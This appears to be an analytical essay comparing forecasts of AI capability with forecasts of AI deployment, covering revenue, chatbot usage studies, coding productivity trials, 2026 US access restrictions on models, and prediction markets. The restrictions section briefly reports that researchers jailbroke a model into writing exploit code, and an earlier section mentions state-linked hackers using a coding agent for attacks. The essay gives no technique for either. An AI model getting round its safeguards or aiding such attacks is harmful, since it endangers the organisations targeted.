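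In 2025, revenue grew by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company Alphabet and 17% at Microsoft. In the first half of 2026, it grew by 30%, 23% and 18% from a year earlier. Operating profits rose too, although Meta's grew by only 10% in that half-year. Luu found Zitron's reasoning as weak as the forecast. Zitron had relied on another company's estimates of how many people used Facebook, while Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline.

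The prediction is hard to score strictly because it gives no date for "dying", and Luu admits that one could still say Meta has not finished dying. Meta and Alphabet also earn much of their money from advertising, so their growth is weak evidence about demand for AI. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is more direct evidence, and it contradicts the view that customers would not pay. It does not show whether AI is a good business, since a company can multiply its sales and still spend more than it earns.

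## What people turned out to use chatbots and coding tools for

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, but not what they do with it. The AI Digest survey had no questions about what people would use AI for, and such forecasts are rare, so the record consists partly of company plans, an office bet and public warnings.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. In one press account of the launch that the programmer Willison (2025) collected, an insider recalls that nobody at the company thought the chatbot was really useful. OpenAI shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, but reversed that decision in November after those tools failed to catch on among its own staff.

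OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview", to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. According to Willison, the highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had signed up within five days.

The employees who bet worked for the company that built the model, so ignorance of its capabilities can't explain their error. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that staff saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. The main changes were that it was free and anyone could use it by typing into a chat window. Even a perfect forecast of the model's test scores would not have shown how much these changes mattered.

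*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately men, but that gap has narrowed sharply, and use has grown faster in lower-income countries.

### Disinformation, hacking and emotional dependence

People wrote down more forecasts of harmful uses than of ordinary ones. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and abusive text. OpenAI released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

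The same fear returned before the many national elections of 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Researchers who studied the elections found a much smaller problem than that ranking suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 AI-generated fakes that went viral during Britain's general election and 11 during the French and European elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, recordings or videos) and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Counts like these miss fakes shared in private messages, and they can't show how many votes a fake changed.

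Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that such fears were overblown, because misinformation was already plentiful and its effect was limited by how many people wanted to read it. A machine that writes false stories for almost nothing changes little if writing them was never the expensive part of a disinformation campaign.

Machine-written disinformation arrived about four years after OpenAI warned of it. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a Russia-linked website that started using OpenAI's models in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and these were about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

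Automated hacking took even longer. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed it among threats plausible within five years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. A forecaster who dismissed the threat in 2023 because little had happened in those five years would have been wrong.

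Emotional dependence on chatbots received much less attention in advance. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks, one of which was that people might rely too much on systems that seem human. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people.

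It is harder to tell how much of this harm the chatbots cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

### What conversation logs show

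Developers now use their own records to measure what people use their products for. They take a sample of conversations and have a language model sort them into categories, so that no employee has to read them. The results depend on the list of categories and on what the researchers count, such as messages or people. Suppose a programmer sends a chatbot 200 messages about code in a week, and four relatives send five each about recipes. Then 91% of the messages are about code, but they come from only 20% of the users.

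Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to label individual messages, giving it up to ten earlier messages as context, and checked its labels against human judgement on a public collection of conversations. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories: practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, and writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

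Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper, reports that users sent more than 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025. A use that makes up only 1.9% of messages would still account for about 340 million a week, so even a small share can affect many people. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, mainly because existing users changed their habits rather than because new users behaved differently. The study understates use at work because it leaves out ChatGPT's business accounts. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI.

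Anthropic's data show a different pattern. The newest edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), covers spring 2026 and counts whole conversations, sampled continuously instead of one week at a time. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). About a sixth of conversations produced code or other technical work, not counting Claude Code.

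Claude's users are far from typical, however. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's accompanying survey work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% of the respondents Anthropic could match to usage data were women. A forecast of how the public would use AI would greatly overestimate programming if it were based on Claude's records, and underestimate it if it were based on ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that studies by developers often answer the developers' own questions. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations, but these contain more casual use.

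The US Census Bureau avoids both problems by surveying a sample of households. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of adults said in June 2025 that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The most common uses they reported were searching for information (35.1%), brainstorming (22.9%), help with work (20.9%) and help with school (11.7%). Only 4.5% said their household had used AI instead of hiring a person.

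These figures show how many people live with someone who uses AI for each purpose, but not how often that person uses it. Respondents may also not know what others in the household do with a chatbot. A teenager, for example, may not tell a parent about using one for homework. The Bureau released the data in April 2026, ten months after collecting them, so a forecaster who relies on them starts from a baseline at least ten months old.

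### Would AI write 90% of code?

AI use has grown fastest in programming, which is also the subject of one of the most disputed forecasts. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as predicting at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months". He added that it might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months.

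This was a deployment forecast with a date, but it didn't specify whose code counted or how to measure AI's share. Suppose a programmer at the company that sells invoice software adds 1,000 lines to the product. An AI agent wrote 600 of them. The programmer rewrote another 250 that the agent had drafted and typed the last 150 by hand. The agent also wrote 3,000 lines of test scripts that the programmer threw away. AI's share is 60% if we count only the product lines it wrote that nobody changed, 85% if we include the lines it drafted, and 96% if we also count the discarded test scripts.

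For programmers in general, the forecast was wrong by any of these measures. AI Productivity reports that AI generated about 25% of Google's code in late 2024 and about 30% of Microsoft's in mid-2025. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a code-sharing site, at about 4%. The full AI share was higher, because that figure leaves out other AI tools and any AI code that people committed under their own names. But it would have had to be more than 20 times higher to reach 90%.

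The forecast looks better if it was about Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, doubted this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* According to AI Productivity, Redwood thought the share was closer to 90% than to 50% if all code that AI had any part in was counted. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI developers. Amodei was therefore roughly right about where companies like his were heading, but he overestimated how quickly everyone else would follow.

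Reviewers have judged the forecast differently. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it after six months, and the chatbot gave it an F. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that has AI models check its verdicts, also lists it as missed. Daring Fireball, a technology blog, had expected to laugh at the forecast a year later but decided its main fault was oversimplification. In an interview with Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, but he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

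### METR's trials of coding tools

A large share of AI-written code doesn't show that programmers get more done. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested for METR whether AI helps them do so. They recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

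The average forecasts of developers, machine learning experts and economists implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76, 62 and 61 minutes with it, respectively. The actual figure was 119 minutes. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Becker and colleagues found some evidence for several causes of the slowdown, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. New programmers, or people starting a small project, might well have saved time with the same tools.

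METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. This reluctance made the effect of AI harder to measure, since some developers refused to take part and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do by hand.

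*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis of the same data, estimated how much these missing tasks and developers might matter. It raised the estimated speed-up from METR's overall figure of 6% to 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high number.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, but this forecast is hard to check if people can't judge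 the effect even afterwards.

The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI. Participants spent eight hours making a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

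In ordinary work, a better model may make less difference. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced developers using Fable 5 to return to older models for two and a half weeks. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that this hardly changed how much of their work was merged, or accepted into a project. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect. The study is observational, and a count of accepted changes doesn't measure improvements in their size or quality.

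Faster coding might not lead to much more finished work, because someone has to check the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that staff produced more code per person as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they had begun using AI to build tools to keep track of the agents, a use hardly anyone would have predicted in 2022.

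### Why kinds of use are hard to predict

Users often discover what a tool is good for after its developer has released it. Anthropic expected developers to use Claude Code for programming, but they soon used it for many other things, which prompted the company to build Cowork. Anthropic also reports that over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while people did more data analysis and wrote more non-code documents. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks on Claude's website fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026, so a forecaster who had correctly named all ten would have covered less than a quarter of what people did.

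Product design also affects what people hand over to AI. In Anthropic's June data, a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session took a single prompt. Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models, but they delegated more even when the model was the same. To forecast this difference, a forecaster would have to know which products a company was going to build and how much it would charge for them, which the company itself may not have decided.

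Lists of work tasks help forecast some of what people will use AI for, since nearly all the work that people later gave Claude involved tasks that researchers had already rated as exposed to AI. But nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT messages in 2025 were unrelated to work. No similar list covers what people do at home, although Anthropic's data suggest that some home use follows a very regular daily pattern once it has begun. Requests for recipes, for example, are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

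Forecasters can't ask about a use that nobody has thought of, but they can ask how much use will fall outside today's categories, or what share of use the ten most common tasks will account for in two years. Similarly, the building supplies wholesaler's finance director doesn't need to know what uses clerks will invent for the invoice software to estimate how much of the AI spending in 2028 will go on things that aren't in this year's plan, and set some money aside for them.

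## Governments and developers deciding who may use a model

People can find new uses for a model only if they have access to it. In 2026, access to the strongest models changed repeatedly while their capabilities stayed the same. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the resulting American arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system".

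| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5); selected organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on both | No customers |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some organisations; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | Some American organisations (Mythos 5); about 20 companies (GPT-5.6) |
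| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5, a day after the department lifts the controls | The public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | The public |

### The same model with different users

Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, including one that had survived in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company would give the model to organisations that maintain important software, and that it did not plan a general release. So hardly anyone could use the model when METR estimated its 80% time horizon in May.

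Nine weeks after that announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filters redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also charged 60% less than it had for Mythos Preview.

The Commerce Department's order arrived three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Export controls restrict which technologies may be sent abroad or shared with foreigners, and this order covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. A forecaster who had predicted the order's exact wording would still have needed to know that Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality to predict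 that Americans would lose access.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, and the order gave no details of the government's concern. But if Anthropic is right, test scores would not have helped anyone predict which model the government would withdraw.

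Fable 5 became available again with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often. The filter made the product slightly less convenient without changing the model's capability.

OpenAI agreed to limit access to GPT-5.6 before launching it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to approved partners at first, and that this was the government's first such request to an American AI company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI released the model broadly 13 days later.

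Such restrictions affect some forecasts more than others. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5% of a year, and customers could use other models in the meantime, so a forecast of total AI use in 2026 would hardly change. But a forecast of the best model open to the public on 20 June that didn't anticipate the restriction would have been wrong.

### Rules that the government has not published

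Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary government review of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists explains that developers may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, and that the order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

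Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues in full that this amounts to licensing. He says no single step created a licence, but after the action against Anthropic every developer had reason to treat a request as an order. A White House official rejected this description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI's behaviour fits both accounts, since a company might comply out of fear or because it expects to benefit from cooperating. Forecasters can avoid the dispute by asking whether a developer will release a model to the public by a certain date.

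Forecasters still have to estimate what officials will do, and unpublished rules make that harder. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June withdrawal as arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed threshold. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into attacks, and how easy they are to find. If the government published a threshold on such a scale, forecasters could estimate the chance that it would allow a model's use partly from test results.

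### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's use of Claude depended on a contract dispute that the model's test scores would not have predicted. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop terms that ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Accrue's *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* describes the designation as effectively barring the department and its contractors from working with Anthropic.

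On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that this decision conflicts with a ruling by a federal court in Northern California on a parallel designation.

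On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A forecaster would also need to know how many similar petitions the court had turned down. If it had turned down 27 in those years, the base rate would be 10%.

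Losing the Pentagon as a customer did little visible damage to Anthropic's business. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut their estimate of the chance that investors would value the company at $500 billion or more in 2026 from 90% to 76% after the designation, then raised it to 83%. Anthropic's revenue that September was still well above the *AI 2027* forecast. A forecast of total use can therefore hold up even when a forecast of one institution's use fails completely.

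### What forecasters and markets expected

Some people anticipated the general direction of policy. A post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls an argument from early June that the voluntary programme was really compulsory preapproval, and calls the analysis "proven correct". The two restrictions that followed support that analysis, but the prediction as recalled has no probability or deadline, and the person who made it also judged whether it was correct.

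Others had good legal reasons to expect restraint. On 8 June Just Security argued that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system with no legal basis. It also noted that the government could invoke a power it already had, and the Commerce Department did so four days later, using export-control law. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls that law a "strained fit" for this purpose, which helps explain why few people expected the government to use it.

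No prediction market seems to have put a probability on the June order or the limits on GPT-5.6 before they happened. A market listed on Mantic did include the designation of Anthropic as a possible outcome before the Pentagon made it formal, but no record of the market's probabilities is available.

Traders quickly began betting on Fable 5's return after it disappeared. The first two forecasts in the table come from the exchange Kalshi, as reported in *Prediction market traders speculate Anthropic will restore access quickly to AI model*. The others come from Polymarket, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) and in *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* on the tracking site Orrery.

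| Forecast made | Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | Fable 5 returns before 1 July | 58% | No, by one day |
| Mid-June | Fable 5 returns by 10 July | 74% | Yes |
| 16 June | The government lifts its ban by 30 June | 49% | Yes, on the last day |
| About 24 June | Fable 5 returns by 31 July | 91% | Yes |
| 30 June | Fable 5 returns by 3 July | 24% | Yes |

A simple model accounts for the early prices. If a ban has the same chance h of ending on any day, the chance that it ends within t days is

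P = 1 − e^(−ht).

Kalshi's 58% for the roughly 17 days left in June implies a daily rate h of about 5%. At that rate, the chance for the 27 days to 10 July is 75%, almost exactly what traders gave. Polymarket's 49% on 16 June implies nearly the same rate. Traders treated the decision as one that could come on any day, with no particular deadline.

On 30 June, hours before the announcement, the market price implied a 24% chance of a return within three days, or about 9% a day. That price was reasonable, even though it jumped to 99% by the next day. A single letter can change access completely, whereas an adoption rate moves by a few percentage points a year, so a forecaster can watch it approach a threshold.

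Some of these markets also had very little trading. Orrery's list included a 41% chance of a return by 30 June, but people had traded only about $40 on that question, so the price was weak evidence of how likely a return was.

### Separate questions for separate decisions

The first and third rows of the table had nearly the same deadline but opposite outcomes, because the government lifted its ban on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Struct (2026) lists a separate market on whether that model would return to at least one American partner. A single question about whether "the ban will end in June" would not have distinguished between these three events.

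Suppose a software company wants to build its invoice product on a new model and needs it to be open to the public by 31 March. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer will have the model technically ready by then. If it is ready, the forecaster gives a 60% chance that the government will raise no objection. The chance of release is

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, or 42%.

The 60% chance of permission has to be conditional on the model being ready. A model that is more useful for invoices may also be more useful to hackers, so evidence that it is more capable can lower its chance of release. Suppose a finished model has a 60% chance of being strong at hacking, and the government would permit 40% of strong models and 90% of weaker ones. The overall chance of permission is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 60%. If tests show that the finished model is strong at hacking, that chance falls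 to 40%.

Estimating readiness and permission separately also makes it easier to see afterwards which estimate to correct. The 58% chance of no release consists of a 30% chance that the model is not ready and a 28% chance that it is ready but lacks permission. If 31 March passes without a release, the two explanations are almost equally likely, and a forecast of release alone would not distinguish between them.

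A second developer may not help the software company as much as it expects. If two developers each have an independent 42% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one will is 66%. But if the government makes the same decision about both, the chance is 0.60 × (1 − 0.30²), or about 55%. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other suggest that forecasters should account for links between these decisions.

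### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

The 60% in this example is a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition comes true. Like the economists' forecasts for a world of very rapid AI progress, it can't be scored if the condition fails. The forecaster therefore needs to define the condition as precisely as the outcome. For example, "technically ready" could mean that the developer has published the model's safety tests. The forecaster also has to specify who gets "permission", since the government let about 20 companies use GPT-5.6 before everyone else.

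Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. A forecaster might expect fewer hacking incidents with models that the government has approved than with models it has restricted. Officials may approve the safer models, so this difference would not show that approval prevents hacking.

Both kinds of forecast require someone to think of the question first, and apparently nobody running a market did so for the June order. Writing scenarios can help people find such questions. A scenario is a consistent account of how events might unfold, and its writer need not think it likely. Someone writing one in which Fable 5 disappeared would have had to work out which existing law the government could use, what might prompt it to act, and whether Anthropic could tell Americans from foreigners. Each of these could have become a forecasting question. But a detailed story tends to seem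 more probable than it is, even though adding details can't make it more probable. Forecasters should therefore assign probabilities to a short list of outcomes that covers every possibility.

The software company might list four possible outcomes: an open release on time, a preview for approved companies, an open release followed by withdrawal, and no release by 31 March. A product tied to one new model would fail in the last two cases, and in the second unless the company was approved for the preview. The company can see this without knowing which outcome is most likely. When Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a company that had already tested its invoice software on Opus 4.8 could have kept working that weekend.

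## Is deployment harder to forecast than capability?

The withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that deployment is harder to forecast than capability, because test scores would not have helped anyone foresee it. Other cases suggest the opposite. The table lists forecasts of both deployment and capability, along with the stage between a method and its effects that best explains each result.

| What someone forecast | Horizon | Direction and size of the miss | Stage that explains it |
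|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1925: a revolution in corn breeding | 10–15 years | About right | Adoption: farmers gained at once |
| Dunn, 1904: a motor even on very small machines | "Soon" | Too early by a decade or more | Complementary investment |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Too early by at least four years, except for some single findings | Capability |
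| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides are self-driving | 5 years | Far too high: almost none were | Capability: rare failures |
| Waymo, 2018: up to a million rides a day | About 4 years | Still 14 times too high in late 2026 | Capability, then expansion city by city |
| Superforecasters, 2022: carbon dioxide removed from the air | 2 years | 32 times too high | Building plants |
| OpenAI staff, 2022: people trying ChatGPT | 1 week | At least 10 times too low | Product design |
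| American firms, 2023–26: their own use of AI | 6 months | Within 2 points on average, in both directions | Adoption |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | Far too high for programmers in general | Adoption |
| AI Digest survey: AI developers' revenue | 1 year | Too low by a factor of 1.9 | Adoption and intensity, plus an outdated baseline |
| AI Digest survey: hacking benchmark | 1 year | 20 points too low | Capability |
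| Expert panel, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | 5 years | Too late by over four years | Capability |
| AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open problem | About 30 years | Too late by about 28 years | Capability |
| Traders, 2026: Fable 5 returns before July | 2 weeks | 58% likely, but it returned on 1 July | Permission |

### Where forecasters expect too much or too little

Forecasters have most overestimated the use of machines that have to be built, need permission or must almost never fail, and most underestimated the use of a free chatbot website. This makes sense because someone who wants to try a chatbot needs nobody's approval and loses little if it makes a mistake, while a robotaxi company needs a fleet, a permit and millions of miles without a serious crash.

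There are exceptions in both directions. Electric cars need factories and official approval, yet Chinese sales reached a level that forecasters in the 2016 tournament had given only a 7% chance. Programmers can start using a coding tool whenever they like, but Amodei overestimated how much they would use one. Machine-written disinformation also arrived about four years after OpenAI warned of it, although it faced few obstacles. A use can spread quickly when people are free to start, but only if they want it.

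The cases also differ in who made the forecasts and when. Most of the overestimates about driverless cars came from people who were selling them, while most of the underestimates of AI revenue came from people with nothing to sell. The robotaxi promises came before 2020, and the revenue forecasts came during an unusually fast period for AI. A dozen well-known cases can't separate these explanations. The pattern supports a reasonable first guess about the direction of an error, but it is little help in estimating the size.

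### How errors multiply

The best argument that deployment is harder to forecast is that it depends on more things. Suppose a country has 10,000 building supplies wholesalers, and a forecaster wants to know how many invoices software will book for them each month in 2028:

invoices booked by software = wholesalers × share with a suitable product available × share of those that adopt it × invoices per adopter × share of those invoices put through the software

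If 60% have a suitable product, 30% of those adopt it, and each adopter puts half of its 4,000 invoices through it, the total is 3.6 million invoices.

The number of wholesalers is known, but the other four factors are uncertain. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(ln U) = Var(ln f₁) + Var(ln f₂) + Var(ln f₃) + Var(ln f₄)

Here U is the total and f₁ to f₄ are the uncertain factors. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that each factor's estimate is within 1.5 times its true value in either direction, and the errors in the logs follow a bell curve. The four equal variances add, so the log of the total has twice the standard deviation of the log of a single factor. The 80% interval for the total therefore extends by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, in each direction, from 1.6 to 8.1 million invoices.

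The errors may not be independent. A cheaper product would probably raise both the share of wholesalers that adopt it and the share of invoices they put through it. If all four errors always moved together, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the interval would run from 0.7 to 18 million. Errors that tend to offset each other would narrow the interval. For example, higher adoption would include more late adopters, who may use the software less.

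Uncertainty about capability often adds little uncertainty to a deployment forecast, even though capability affects several of these factors. Once software reads invoices well enough, for example, better models hardly change how much wholesalers use it. If doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete raised use by only 10%, a forecaster who got task length wrong by a factor of four would get use wrong by just 21%.

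Deployment also needs more people to agree. If the developer, the software company, the auditor, the finance director and the clerks each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to a plan, the chance that all five agree is 33%. Some decisions also have a threshold, so a small change in an official's view can stop use entirely. Forecasters often start from poor data too. The expert panel's figure for working hours assisted by AI, for example, was about half the revised figure.

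Finally, people act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. Wallace founded a seed company after predicting the success of hybrid corn. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the resulting shortage of radiologists would have given hospitals a stronger reason to use AI. Capability forecasts have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues list it among the limits of forecasting artificial general intelligence, and a forecast of rapid progress can attract the money that pays for that progress.

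### Why totals can be easier than their parts

A forecaster can extrapolate AI developers' total revenue instead of estimating each factor, because past revenue already reflects how many customers they had, how much those customers used and what they paid. The main uncertainty is then the growth rate. A forecaster who misjudges yearly growth by a factor of 1.5, always in the same direction, will be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 2.25 after two. With errors of that size, extrapolating is more accurate than multiplying the four uncertain factors over one year, and equally accurate over two. In the AI Digest survey, the median participant misjudged one year's revenue growth by a factor of about 1.4 once we correct the baseline.

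Many small decisions also average out. If each of 10,000 wholesalers has an independent 20% chance of adopting the software, the expected total is 2,000, with a standard deviation of only 40. Forecasting whether a particular wholesaler will adopt it is much harder. A forecast of total use can still fail, because averaging does not remove the effects of shared causes, such as a new law or a price cut.

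Firms partly know their own plans, which helps explain why their forecasts of AI use six months ahead have been fairly good. No comparable group knows what next year's models will be able to do. Developers come closest, but even they must wait for the results of training.

Capability forecasts also have a poor record beyond a year or so. The errors in mathematics are the clearest recent examples. Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed early forecasts of AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress by 1978.

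In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to do any human work within 20 years, but that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as rough manual work and dealing with others face to face. The second prediction, about deployment, has held up better, partly because the first was so wrong and machines couldn't do the jobs he expected people to keep.

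According to Muehlhauser, AI hype from 1956 to 1973 was about general intelligence, while hype in the early 1980s was more about the commercial use of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. People have therefore been too optimistic about both capability and deployment in the past. Although they have underestimated AI recently, they may not always do so.

Opinions about capability can also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier in the second of two surveys taken a year apart. The two medians can't both have been good forecasts, although revising a forecast isn't itself an error.

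### What larger studies of forecasts measured

Researchers have checked hundreds of old technology forecasts, but hardly any of them compared technical forecasts with forecasts of use.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. A panel graded these forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) puts the share at about 45% and concludes that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95%.

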